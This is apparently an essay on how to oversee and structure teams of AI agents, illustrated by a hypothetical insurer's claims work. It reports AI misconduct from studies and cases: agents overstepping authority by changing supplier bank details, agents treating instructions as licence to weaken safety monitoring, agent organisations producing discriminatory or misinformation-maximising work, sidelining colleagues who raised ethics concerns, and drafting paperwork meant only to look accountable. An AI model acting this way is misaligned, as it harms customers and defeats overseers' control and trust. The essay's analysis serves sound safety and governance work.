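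Reid and colleagues recommend setting a limit on how much each reviewer handles at each level of risk. When the queue exceeds that limit, the company must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers form their own judgement before they see the machine's, and record a reason whether they agree or disagree with it. Mitchell and colleagues add breaks, rotation, regular practice without AI, and a rule that nobody reviews work they would benefit from approving. All of these measures take time, and some would reduce the 90 checks a day.

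Oversight may take less effort when people are asked to make fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to carry out a single action but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. People seem to engage more with a plan, although many of the single actions were surely harmless and users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

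Experienced users also move away from approving each step. In Anthropic's earlier study, people new to Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the more experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They were still overseeing it, although the figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

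### Testing the reviewers

An insurer can test whether its reviewers notice errors by planting some. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers before it changed Claude Code's default from asking users for permission to having a program check each action. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

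The program blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught six that it missed, so requiring both to approve every action would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%. Anthropic was arguing for its new default, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. But an inflated repair bill is much harder to spot than these commands, which were obvious.

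The insurer could place one invented overpayment a day in each reviewer's queue and have software block the payment whatever the reviewer decides. Reid and colleagues also suggest replaying past near misses. If the right answer to an old case is uncertain, reviewers would first judge it with plenty of time. The insurer would then check how many of the same problems people catch under a normal workload, to see how much the workload matters.

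Twenty planted errors reveal fairly little about one person, since a reviewer who catches 12 of them could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 36% to 81%. The results are more useful for judging whether the department as a whole has too much to review. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the results to assess staff. They suggest giving reviewers who miss errors a break, a change of task or more training. Planted errors also cover only the kinds of mistake that someone has thought of. For example, nobody would have planted a claim with matchable tiles before realising that agents needed to ask about them.

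In Reid and colleagues' other test, reviewers reconstruct a finished case. This can uncover such gaps because it also tests the records. Reid and colleagues recommend recording how confident the reviewers are, which would show whether they are wrongly confident, as Dissanayake and colleagues' participants were.

The insurer could give the kitchen claim to two groups of reviewers who have never seen it. One group would get only the operator's view, and the other would get the full records and unlimited time. Both would have to work out why the insurer paid £4,800 and where someone could have stopped the payment. If only the second group discovers that no agent compared the photographs with the estimate, the operator's view needs to show whether an agent has made that comparison. If neither group does, the insurer should ask an experienced investigator to try with the same records. If the investigator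 fails too, the insurer probably isn't recording enough.

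## Which fixed structures make a changing organisation readable?

An investigator can reconstruct the kitchen claim only if every team leaves usable records, however it divides the work. A rule requiring such records is one of several things the insurer could keep fixed while its agents and their tasks and methods change from claim to claim.

### Five things to hold fixed

The insurer could fix roles, the order of work, records, authority or a named owner. Each choice shows outsiders something different and leaves agents a different kind of freedom.

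| Held fixed | What people can see | What agents can still change | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | Who had each duty, and which duties nobody carried out | Which agent fills a role, and how it works | Whether the agent did what its role suggests |
| Order of work | How far a claim has got, and which results each agent could use | Who does each step, and what they contribute | Who had the power to decide |
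| Records | What happened, in the same form for every team | Roles, team members and the order of work | Anything agents did outside the recording software |
| Authority | Which agent could pay, refuse or grant access at a given moment | How agents reach a decision | Whether the decision was right |
| Named owner | Which person must answer for the work | Everything else | How the agents did the work |

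An outsider can learn a lot from fixed roles, but they also take away the freedom to divide each claim differently. Fixed steps can provide some of the same information. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025), which applies organisation science to AI agents, compares two designs for a system that diagnoses patients. In the knowledge-based design, agents imitate medical specialists and the system combines their opinions. In the task-based design, each agent handles a few steps of a standard procedure. The knowledge-based design makes it easier to choose experts to suit the patient, while the task-based design makes it easier to find faults and enforce rules because every decision follows a predictable path.

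At the insurer, an agent that acts as a plumbing expert might contribute at any point in a claim, or not at all. But a step called "compare the estimate with the photographs" has a known place, so the head of claims can see whether an agent has completed it without knowing which agent that was or what it called itself.

A named owner is the fixed structure that restricts agents least. Surace, a commentator quoted in Enterprise Security Tech's report on government guidance about agents, thinks "every agent should have a human owner" who approves what it can do and which systems it can touch. The guidance itself recommends giving each agent a distinct identity and narrow privileges.

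A hypothetical case in Bradshaw's *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (2026) shows why an agent needs limits on its authority as well as a named sponsor. A company in a hurry lets a purchasing agent use an existing software account with broad powers. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has bought items outside company policy, awarded contracts without competition and changed suppliers' bank details while "fixing" data. The agent had no sponsor, and the evidence is scattered over chats, prompts and tool logs. A sponsor would have given the auditors someone to question, but only a limit on the agent's authority would have stopped it from changing the bank details.

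An organisation that wants to keep its teams fluid should probably start by fixing who has authority, what gets recorded and who owns the work, since agents can still choose their roles and methods. It can also fix the order of steps when one depends on another. For example, an insurer has to price the damage before it pays a claim.

### An identity for each agent

None of these structures helps much if several agents share one name in the log. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) worked on this problem throughout 2026. In February, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposes applying existing identity standards to agents. The project would study how to distinguish agents from people, control what agents can access, link them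 to the users who delegate authority to them, log their actions, and track where their prompts and data came from.

The paper consists mostly of questions. One is whether an agent's identity should be fixed or depend on its task. Another is how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the summary of a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

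In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* drew on those comments to recommend that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the person or system operating it. The insurer could then tell apart the household and motor agents, which both appeared in its log as "claims-service". This would also stop agents from acting under a person's login. If an agent refuses a claim while logged in as the head of claims, the log records the refusal as hers, and neither she nor the customer can prove otherwise.

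An agent's credentials should also expire when its work ends. Many agents use an API key, a string of characters that gives anyone who presents it access to a service. An agent may run for forty minutes while its key works for a year, and NIST points out that companies often leave such keys unprotected in files and logs. Existing standards offer better options. SPIFFE gives each running program a cryptographic identity, and OAuth 2.0 provides access tokens, which can be short-lived and limited to particular actions. An OAuth extension called DPoP makes many stolen tokens useless by requiring whoever presents one to prove that they hold a matching secret key. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

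These tools could let an organisation combine temporary identities with permanent records. The insurer could give each agent a new identity for each claim and record who authorised the agent, for which task and on which model. The identity would expire with the agent, but an auditor could still look up the record a year later.

NIST has not yet produced its full guide, which is meant to include working examples built with commercial products. In October it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series. On the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), NIST's NCCoE still invites comments on a rolling basis.

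The first phase will cover agents inside a single enterprise and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. It could help the insurer identify its own five agents but would help less with the repair firm's agent. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by how much common governance the agents have. In the first, one organisation governs every agent, as in an internal claims pipeline. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules. In the third, agents meet on public infrastructure that no central authority governs. Once the repair firm's agent writes in the claim file, the insurer is no longer in the first setting, and the two companies need to agree on how their agents will identify themselves. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity as part of the infrastructure that is still missing.

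### Handoffs in a set format

The kitchen claim went wrong because agents relied on another agent's summary of the damage. In *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (August 2026), a draft design for agent organisations, independent researcher Lucian Zhu proposes that agents hand over records and use messages only to point to them.

Each piece of work starts with a task card. It states the goal, the approved inputs, the required outputs, how to tell when the work is complete and which other tasks it depends on. The agent that takes the card also commits to a budget and a deadline. When it finishes, it hands over

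h = ⟨c, e, p̂, k⟩,

where c is what the agent claims to have found, e is the evidence, p̂ is its confidence and k is what the work cost.

For the kitchen claim, the estimator's card would list the customer's form and photographs as inputs. The estimator might return a price of £900 for one corner, links to the three photographs it used, a confidence of 80% and the amount of computing it needed. The next agent could open the photographs itself, even if the estimator no longer existed. Zhu doesn't take the stated confidence on trust, so the insurer would have to check whether estimates marked 80% are right about 80% of the time.

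Zhu also suggests keeping some information off the card. An estimator that knows the insurer hopes to pay little may look harder for signs that the floor was already damaged. The card can omit that preference and give only the standard the estimate must meet. Zhu presents this as an idea to test, since some context defines what a correct answer is, such as which country's building rules apply.

A set format makes omissions visible, because an empty evidence field is easier to spot than a missing sentence in a long message. But two agents may still understand the same field differently. The insurer could reduce that risk by defining "authorised" separately for repairs and for payments.

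### Authority that narrows

When an agent starts another agent, it should be able to pass on some or all of its authority but never more than it has. If P is the set of things an agent can access and Q is the set of changes it can authorise, the rule is

P(new agent) ⊆ P(parent) and Q(new agent) ⊆ Q(parent),

where ⊆ means "contains nothing outside". An agent that can settle the kitchen claim may therefore start a helper that can look up tile prices but not pay anyone. In Zhu's design, every helper must receive a reduced set of powers and cannot enlarge it.

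Payment limits need an extra rule. Suppose an agent that can pay up to £5,000 starts five helpers with the same limit. None of them has more authority than its parent, but together they could pay out £25,000. The insurer has to either divide the £5,000 among them or count all their payments against one total.

Software further down the chain also needs information about what the original person authorised. NIST mentions exploratory work on a specification called Transaction Tokens, which would carry this information along a chain of people and agents so that authority narrows with each delegation.

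The form of delegation also affects where an investigator should look after a failure. Xian and colleagues compare three arrangements. If one agent selects and uses every tool, it is accountable for all the actions. If that agent works through agents supplied by outside companies, it is accountable for choosing the supplier, and each supplier is responsible for its own tools. If a team of specialised agents handles the tools, an investigator can assess each agent on its own stage of the work. A company still has to answer for the failure, and more than one may have to if outside suppliers are involved.

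In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had read routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. This shows why an agent's authority should not depend on how it interprets its instructions. Zhu likewise holds that a prompt can lead an agent to propose an action, but only software outside the model can authorise it.

### Permission, privilege and leases

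Zhu separates two kinds of power. Permission covers which files an agent can read, which tools and channels it can use, and where it can write. Privilege covers which changes to the organisation it can authorise, such as approving work, publishing a document, starting another agent or granting access.

Access to information and the power to act need different safeguards. The insurer can keep an agent away from customers' medical records by giving it no way to open them. But an agent that approves payments has to see the case it is deciding, so hiding information can't make its power safe. Zhu instead limits an agent's privileges by narrowing their scope, making them expire, requiring a second approval for serious decisions, and keeping changes reversible where possible.

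An agent receives both kinds of power in a lease, which Zhu writes as

γ = ⟨a, τ, P, Q, b, t₀, t_exp, q⟩.

The lease names the agent a and the task τ, and grants permission P and privilege Q. It sets a budget b, starts at t₀ and expires at t_exp. It also includes a handle, q, for revoking it early. The lease also ends if the agent finishes, uses up its budget, or stops sending the regular signal that shows it is still running. An agent without a task has a private workspace and almost no power over anything else.

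Zhu's organisation therefore keeps a pool of dormant specialists instead of a conventional permanent staff. Each specialist is a reusable set of skills, tools and reference material. When a claim arrives, an ordinary program called the Workflow Protocol chooses specialists and arranges them. If each step depends on the last, it should often choose a single agent. If the work divides naturally, it can start several agents and assign one to combine their results. When the work ends, the team dissolves and its leases end.

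Zhu borrows from human organisations selectively. A designer should first identify the problem a human structure solves, then check whether agents have it too. Like people, agents have limited attention, but they don't have careers, so Zhu divides information among them and doesn't copy ranks. Zhu combines a mechanistic set of records with organic teams, drawing on Burns and Stalker's contrast between mechanistic and organic firms and Adler and Borys's idea of enabling rules.

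### Four stores and three groups

Zhu divides an organisation's records into four stores, based on how long the records must last and how consistent they must stay. Each store has its own rules about who can change it.

| Store | What it holds | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime | Task cards, working files and current leases | The agents on the task, for as long as it lasts |
| Log | Accepted changes, who authorised them, and links to evidence | Software adds entries, and no agent can edit or delete them |
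| Artifacts | Approved work, including older versions | A reviewer must approve each addition |
| Knowledge | Reviewed methods, references and lessons from incidents | Only an approved proposal can change it |

Zhu's rules would make it harder for a mistake to become a precedent. The empty file that misled agents in the AI Village would have stayed in one task's runtime unless a reviewer approved it. Similarly, an agent that writes "checked" after only adding up a bill could not change the insurer's official definition of the word. Later agents could still pick up the habit from old claims if they had permission to read them.

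For each action, the log records the agent, task, lease, time and version of the rules, with links to evidence. It leaves out the model's private reasoning. It also stores a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, for each input and output. An auditor can use the hash to confirm that a photograph is the one the agent used, but cannot recreate a deleted photograph from it.

The system clears the runtime when a task ends, which could cause trouble for investigators because some of what agents received may exist only there. Chen and colleagues found failures much harder to trace without agents' inputs. The insurer should therefore copy those inputs to permanent storage, including messages from the repair firm and drafts that nobody approved.

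Zhu also sorts agents into three groups. An agent's powers depend on its group, not its specialism, so a specialist in water damage could do the work on one claim and review another.

| Group | What it can see | What it can authorise | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | The files and tools for its task | Using those tools, and starting helpers with reduced powers | Approve its own work |
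| Review | Nothing until a case needs a decision, then only that case | Approving, rejecting, publishing, undoing changes and granting leases, within a set scope | Open a case for itself or erase history |
| Supervision | Samples from all four stores | Raising a flag, or halting a task | Approve or rewrite work, or choose what replaces it |

Suppose a supervisor samples the kitchen claim and notices that the estimator never opened the photographs. It flags the claim and links to the file log. The Workflow Protocol then opens the case to a reviewer, which confirms the problem and sends the estimate back. The supervisor can't substitute its own price, and the reviewer can't choose which cases it decides. The old department had a simpler version of this separation, in which the adjuster who set the amount couldn't release the money.

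For small, low-risk work, Zhu allows one model to review and supervise in separate contexts. More serious work calls for separate agents, and for different models where the agents might otherwise share blind spots. Claudius and its manager, for example, seem to have shared blind spots.

People use a control panel to start tasks, see current leases, make decisions and stop the system. A "Translation Agent" turns their requests into draft task cards but cannot approve its own interpretation. Zhu also sorts changes by risk. Agents can make routine, reversible changes under rules approved beforehand, while a reviewer must approve more important ones. Changes that are hard to reverse need a second approval from another reviewer, an ordinary program or a person. When nobody is available, risky decisions wait.

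### Paying one claim

The central rule of Zhu's design determines when a proposed change takes effect. Let e be the proposed change and S the current state of the organisation. Let Γ be the set of active leases, and let P and Q be the current permissions and privileges. Then

Valid(e, S) = Schema(e) ∧ LeaseActive(e, Γ) ∧ Authorized(e, P, Q) ∧ Precondition(e, S),

where ∧ means "and". The change must have the right format, fall under an active lease, lie within the agent's authority, and meet every condition that has to hold beforehand. If any of the four checks fails, nothing changes. If they all pass, software makes the change and adds it to the log.

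Suppose the estimator has priced the damaged corner at £900. The Workflow Protocol gives a reviewer agent a lease from 10.20 to 10.35 to approve one payment of up to £5,000 on this claim. The insurer treats payments as hard to reverse, so it requires a second approval from a program that compares the amount and the payee with the estimate. The table shows what happens if the reviewer proposes the payment at 10.28, and if it waits for a reply from the repair firm and proposes it at 10.37.

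| Check | Proposed at 10.28 | Proposed at 10.37 |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Passes: the proposal gives the claim number, payee, amount and evidence | Passes |
| Lease | Passes: seven minutes remain | Fails: the lease expired two minutes ago |
| Authority | Passes: £900 is within the limit, on the right claim | Fails: the reviewer's powers ended with the lease |
| Preconditions | Passes: the claim is open and unpaid, an agent has compared the photographs with the estimate, and the program agrees | Passes |
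| Result | The software pays £900 and logs the payment | No money moves |

The lease and authority checks can also give different results. A £6,000 payment at 10.28 would fall under an active lease but exceed the reviewer's authority, so the software would refuse it.

The software refuses the late payment, even though it was correct, because the insurer doesn't want powers to remain in use after the decision they were meant for. The reviewer can easily ask for a new lease and propose the payment again. The software would then repeat every check, and would refuse the payment if another agent had already paid the claim. The insurer must decide beforehand whether the software finishes or cancels an action that is under way when a lease expires, such as a bank transfer.

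Zhu's rule adds only valid changes to the log. The insurer should also record refused attempts, because an agent that repeatedly tries to pay without authority is worth investigating even if it never succeeds.

The rule would have stopped the original £4,800 payment only if the insurer had already made the comparison with the photographs a precondition. It would not have helped with the tiles that might have been matched, because nobody had thought to require a check for a match. A payment can pass all four checks and still be wrong, but if the software works as intended, the rule guarantees that the head of claims can find out which agent approved the payment and under which lease.

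### Measuring what the rule covers

Zhu proposes a measure of how well the records support this kind of search. A material transition is a change that matters to the organisation, such as a payment or a refusal. Audit coverage is

A = (material transitions with a valid lease and evidence) ÷ (all material transitions).

If the insurer makes 200 material changes in a morning and 188 have both a valid lease and evidence, its coverage is 188 ÷ 200 = 94%.

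The other 12 need an explanation. Perhaps nine had a valid lease but no evidence, because the insurer had not made evidence a precondition for that kind of change. The other three might be payments that someone made through the old shared account without a lease.

The total should not come from the agents' own log, because those three payments bypassed the software and would be missing from it. The log would list only 197 changes, so coverage would appear to be 188 ÷ 197, or about 95%, and the department would seem slightly better controlled than it is. The insurer should count payments from its bank statements and refusals from the letters it sent. It should also look at the 12 changes themselves, since one of them could be the largest payment of the morning.

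### Stopping every agent

Reid and colleagues warned that stopping an agent may leave the agents it started still running. Leases let the insurer deal with this without finding every helper. Each helper's lease names its task, so software can revoke every lease for the kitchen claim at once. A forgotten helper may keep computing, but it can no longer pay, refuse or book anything.

Zhu describes three levels of shutdown. A supervisor can halt any task, and the agent doing the work can halt its own. Normally only a reviewer can stop a whole group of agents, but an automatic safety check or a person can do it if the reviewer fails. Only a person can stop the entire organisation, with a single action that ends all active leases and prevents new ones. The control panel keeps its own list of active leases, so the shutdown still works if the main records are unavailable.

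Like the payment rule, shutdown works only if the enforcing software handles every action that matters. Zhu says the guarantee fails if any tool or login bypasses that software. If the shared "claims-service" account still works, a helper that has the password can pay a claim without a lease and carry on after a shutdown. The insurer must therefore remove shared logins, as NIST advises, before it can rely on leases. It also cannot stop the repair firm's agent, although it can close that agent's access to the claim file.

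Zhu reports building a prototype and testing it on small samples. The tests show that the system can be built, but not that it works better than a simpler one, and Zhu doesn't claim that it does. The draft proposes later experiments that would compare the system with alternatives, including a strong single agent, and would remove the leases, the separate groups or the four stores one at a time. A lease can also be so narrow that it hides a document that would have changed a decision, or so broad that it offers little protection.

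### Who can change the structure

The fire service and the flash organisations had rules for changing their own structure. In Zhu's design, agents can propose changes to lasting policy or knowledge, but someone must review them first. Dochkina suggests a broader scheme, a "constitution" of three rings.

The innermost ring contains the organisation's mission, its values and the right of agents to abstain from a task. Only people can change these. The middle ring covers performance measures, governance and audit, where the system can propose changes but people must approve them. In the outer ring, agents can adjust how they coordinate, including batch sizes and thresholds, and test alternatives on their own. Dochkina's principle is that people should have more control over the organisation's purpose, and agents more control over its methods.

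The scheme is easy to understand, but it leaves unclear which ring some important decisions belong in. The insurer's £5,000 payment limit is a threshold, and agents might find that raising it speeds up claims. Any threshold that limits authority should therefore be in one of the inner rings. Some rules about the order of work should be there too, because Dochkina's most successful protocol relied on an order that the agents did not choose, and the scheme puts coordination in the ring they control.

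The right to abstain also needs a limit. If every agent can decline to compare the estimate with the photographs, the comparison might never be made. Zhu's preconditions would solve this by blocking the payment until an agent has made it. The two proposals fit together fairly well, because the rings set out who can change a rule, while leases and preconditions apply the rule to a particular claim. Dochkina calls the constitution a theoretical model and has not tested it as a way of governing agents.

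Xian and colleagues offer a test for deciding which organisational principles to adopt. They call a principle H constructive if

E[R(S; H)] > E[R(S; H₀)],

where S is the system of agents, R is a measure of its performance, H₀ is a baseline principle, and E is the average over a set of tasks. In other words, a structure is worth having if agents perform better with it than with the alternative. They call such principles machine-compatible when they take account of how agents differ from people, and they warn against copying a human organisation's structure unchanged.

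The result depends on what R measures. If the insurer measures only speed and cost, it will probably reject the rule that one agent sets the amount and another releases the money. If it also measures wrong payments and how long auditors take to reconstruct a claim, it might accept the rule. Xian and colleagues focus mainly on reliability, so an organisation that cares about legibility has to add it to R.

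Their advice on managing agents is also looser than Zhu's, because they count changes to role prompts as a way to shape behaviour, alongside outside checks and restrictions. Prompts may well improve an agent's work, but they don't limit what it can do.

Xian and colleagues also describe a trade-off between monitoring agents and adapting them. A fixed workflow takes little work to monitor because it repeats the same few actions, but most of it has to change when the task does. A general-purpose team needs less work to adapt and more to monitor, because it can do so many things. Xian and colleagues judged these differences rather than measuring them, but they fit the insurer's situation. The insurer could fix most of the steps for burst-pipe claims, which arrive every day, and keep its changing teams for claims that fit no routine, such as a flood that damages forty flats at once.

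## Do these structures keep agents in line, and what do they cost?

Leases, fixed steps and complete records let the head of claims see which agent refused a claim and on whose authority, but the refusal may still be unfair. To test whether set duties and reviewers improve agents' conduct, researchers can give the same job to one agent and to an organisation of agents running on the same model, then compare the results.

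### One agent against an organisation

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Daniel Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on 12 tasks in which harmful solutions tend to earn more money. Most of the team work at Anthropic. Daniel Zhu is a different person from Lucian Zhu, who designed the leases.

In ten tasks, a consultancy answers clients' requests for proposals. Shen and colleagues modelled each request on conduct that a US federal agency had acted against. In one, a bank wants 25% more profit from consumer lending. It points out that lower-income households and some minority communities bring in 3.2 times as much revenue per dollar lent, because they often refinance and pay late fees. This request is based on the case of Countrywide Financial, which paid $335 million to settle allegations of discriminatory lending. The consultancy's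 agents have fixed jobs: managers oversee the work, specialists analyse one area such as costs, and interns do single tasks such as searching the web. They email one another, and a communication director writes the proposal.

In the other two tasks, a project manager splits a job into tickets for coding agents, which approve one another's work. One team builds a system that picks 50 articles from a news collection to attract as many views as possible. False stories in the collection tend to attract more views than true ones. The other team builds a system that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

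Seven AI models graded the proposals on business value and ethics. The ethics rubric came from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude, so a low ethics score means the agents departed from their developer's standard. Shen and colleagues scored the software tasks without judges, by running the code to find its views, false stories, costs and missed sepsis cases. They converted every score to a scale from 0 to 1. They also asked the single agent in the consultancy tasks to act out a discussion among the firm's staff, to reduce the chance that role-play alone would explain a difference.

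The table shows how much higher or lower organisations scored than single agents, for Claude Opus 4.1 and its successor, Opus 4.5.

| Setting | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News articles | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

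In all three settings, organisations of Opus 4.1 agents achieved better business results than single agents but behaved less ethically. Refusals explain part of the difference in the consultancy. A single agent sometimes declined the job, which earned it a perfect ethics score and a poor business score. In an organisation, the other agents stopped emailing the one that refused and finished the proposal without it. When Shen and colleagues removed all refusals, the ethics gap shrank only from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale.

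Paid raters, who judged 74 proposals without knowing which system had written them, also scored the organisations lower on ethics, with an average of 0.38 against 0.72 for single agents. They were told to rate what would happen if a company carried out the proposal, so an agent could not earn credit with cautious wording. The raters were not ethicists, and only one person rated each proposal, so it is unclear how closely they would have agreed.

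### Narrow jobs and agreeable reviewers

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why. One explanation is that a manager divides the job into smaller tasks, and any constraint it doesn't write into those tasks tends to get lost. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents making financial projections or searching the web did their work without mentioning any. An agent working alone saw the whole request and always reasoned explicitly about ethics.

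In the news task, one organisation's README, the file that explains a program to its users, listed limiting misinformation as a goal. But a different agent wrote the ranking code, which put the articles most likely to be false at the top. Misinformation made up 88% of the articles the organisation's system recommended, compared with 20% for a single agent's system. The organisation's articles drew 4.1 million views and the single agent's 2.7 million.

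The other explanation is that agents which noticed a problem failed to correct the others. In the consultancy, colleagues ignored emails about ethics and then excluded the senders from later emails. In another run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked the agent responsible for the ranking engine to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the strategy without pointing out the conflict. Reviewers mostly ran the existing tests and accepted the work.

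Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may even make the other agents less careful, since each can assume that ethics is someone else's job. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when it happens in people. The explanation fits the transcripts, but testing it would require comparing organisations with and without reviewers.

### Would a different structure help?

Shen and colleagues also sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents. They varied the structure (hierarchical, flat, run through a central agent or randomly connected), the mix of specialists and generalists, and who could email whom. None of this made much difference, although hierarchies and centralised organisations scored slightly lower on both business and ethics. The agents' instructions mattered more. Organisations with a larger share of agents told to ignore ethics behaved less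 ethically and produced more business value.

The insurer therefore can't expect a clearer organisational chart to make its agents fairer. It could give an estimator, a fraud checker and a payments agent clear roles and still treat customers worse than one agent handling the whole claim would. Each agent could do its job properly without any of them having to check whether it was fair to refuse a customer over one old photograph.

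This doesn't show that free roles are better, because all the organisations had assigned roles and Shen and colleagues compared them only with single agents. A team that chose its own roles would also divide the work, and could lose the same constraints. The result is more useful for deciding what goes on a task card. Lucian Zhu would leave the insurer's wish to pay little off the estimator's card, which seems sensible, but the duty to treat the customer fairly should be on every card.

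The ethics gap also depends heavily on the model. With the newer Opus 4.5, it nearly closed in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. In the news task, it stayed as wide as before because single agents and organisations became more careful by the same amount. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1's single agents already scored poorly on ethics, and GPT-5-mini's agents often failed to format their emails correctly, which made its organisations bad at business. Shen and colleagues graded GPT models against OpenAI's own published standard and found differences in only some scenarios.

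Anthropic has since released newer models than these two, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones. The result from the news task should stay relevant for longer. In that task, organisations did not catch up with single agents when the single agents behaved better. A company that tests each agent separately may miss how they behave together. It is less clear what the company should do next. Shen and colleagues mention in their introduction that simple reviews did not close the gap, but they report no results for this and leave monitors and organisation-wide rules to future work.

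### Hiding information to improve checking

Shen and colleagues found that agents behaved worse when each saw only part of the job, but Waites (2026) argues in *Artificial Organisations* that limiting what agents see can make them more reliable. Human institutions don't assume that their members are trustworthy, so auditors check accounts that other people prepared, and some journals hide authors' names from reviewers. People can break such rules, but an agent cannot open a file if its software has no function for opening it.

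Waites built the Perseverance Composition Engine, a system that writes documents. An agent called the Composer drafts a text from a set of sources. The Corroborator sees both the draft and the sources, and sends the draft back if it contains any unsupported claim. A draft that passes goes to the Critic, which sees the assignment but not the sources, so it has to judge whether the text would convince a reader who hasn't seen the evidence. The Critic gives a score out of 100, and the Composer keeps revising until the score reaches 85.

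In January and February 2026, the system worked on 474 projects using Claude 4.5 models and completed 69% of them. The Corroborator judged 381 of 733 documents (52%) to be fabricated, meaning at least one claim lacked support. In the 98 projects with a full set of scores, the Critic's rating rose by 25 points on average between the first and final drafts. Projects took 4.3 rounds on average.

One assignment was impossible because it asked for a summary of a literature review, but the source was only a list of titles and snippets from a partly failed search. The Composer invented themes in its first draft, and the Corroborator rejected them. Its second draft, which asked for clarification, also failed. Its third was an honest bibliography, which the Critic scored at 28 because it wasn't what the assignment had asked for. In the fourth, the Composer refused to invent a synthesis and offered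 four alternatives, and the Critic scored it at 85. The Composer's instructions already forbade fabrication, so the reviewers may have made it follow an existing rule, although Waites describes the refusal as something nobody had instructed.

The other results are also weaker than they first appear. The Corroborator accepted and rejected nearly equal numbers of documents, which Waites takes as a sign that it was telling good from bad, but tossing a coin would produce the same split. Nobody independently checked its verdicts on the whole set. The process partly guaranteed the rise in scores, because the Composer had to keep revising until the Critic approved. The study didn't compare the system with a single agent that checked its own work. The system also wrote the paper about itself, under Waites's direction. Waites acknowledges all this to some extent, and presents the results as a reason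 to run controlled experiments.

If separation does help in Waites's system, the reason may be that it withholds much less information than Shen and colleagues' organisations did. The Composer has the whole assignment, all the sources and all the feedback, whereas a coding agent in the news team might have only a ticket. The Corroborator also has full access, and only the Critic works without the sources. Because the Corroborator caught the fabrications, Waites's best-known figure is not evidence that withholding information helps.

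Objections also have more force in Waites's system. If the Corroborator rejects a draft, the software doesn't pass it to the Critic, and the Composer has to respond. In the consultancy, an objection was only an email. The news team's reviewers could reject work but had no specific question to answer about it, whereas the Corroborator has instructions to reject anything the sources don't support.

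However, a reviewer of this kind checks whether a proposal is factually accurate, not whether it would cause harm. The organisation's loan proposal relied heavily on the bank's own data about its most profitable customers, so much of it could have passed the Corroborator. To test this explanation, researchers could run Shen and colleagues' tasks with a reviewer that sees the whole request, looks specifically for harm to customers and can block the proposal. The insurer could try the same arrangement for refusals.

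### Records as ceremony

The news team's README gave a better impression of the team than its daily work would have. Sociologists have found the same gap between official documents and daily work in human organisations. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue that formal posts and procedures spread because society expects organisations to have them, even though research kept finding that people ignored them. A company with a safety programme and a personnel department looks modern and responsible, can borrow more easily, and can defend itself against a charge of negligence, whether or not the programme or the department achieves anything. Meyer and Rowan call such structures myths because people take their value for granted without checking their effects.

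General rules often fit particular cases badly, and an organisation that inspected its work closely would expose the mismatch. It may instead separate its formal structure from its work, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Staff sort out problems informally, goals become vague, and managers avoid measuring results. In Meyer and Rowan's example, "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients". People inside and outside the organisation then assume that everyone is acting in good faith and overlook signs to the contrary.

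Meyer and Rowan expected this most where results are hard to judge. Customers and governments can inspect a car much more easily than they can inspect what a school has taught. By the same reasoning, the insurer's records of repair prices are more likely to stay accurate than its records of fair treatment, because anyone can compare a price with a photograph and a builder's invoice.

One of Shen and colleagues' organisations proposed something close to deliberate decoupling. Its plan for the bank focused on areas with household incomes below $45,000. Because some agents had raised ethical concerns, the plan also included a "Compliance Documentation Framework" of written business reasons that the bank could show to regulators. The bank had asked for a strategy it could defend, so the agents were doing what the client wanted. The records would have made the bank look more accountable without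 making its borrowers any better off. But in the news task, the mismatch seems to have been an accident, because the agent that wrote the README couldn't see the ranking code. An outsider reading only the documents could not have told the two cases apart.

Software can prevent some decoupling that human organisations can't. A manager may quietly let an adjuster exceed a payment limit, but a program that requires a valid lease will refuse any payment without one, unless someone can bypass it. The program can't easily check whether the attached evidence supports the payment, so an agent could meet the evidence requirement with a photograph that no agent had compared with the estimate.

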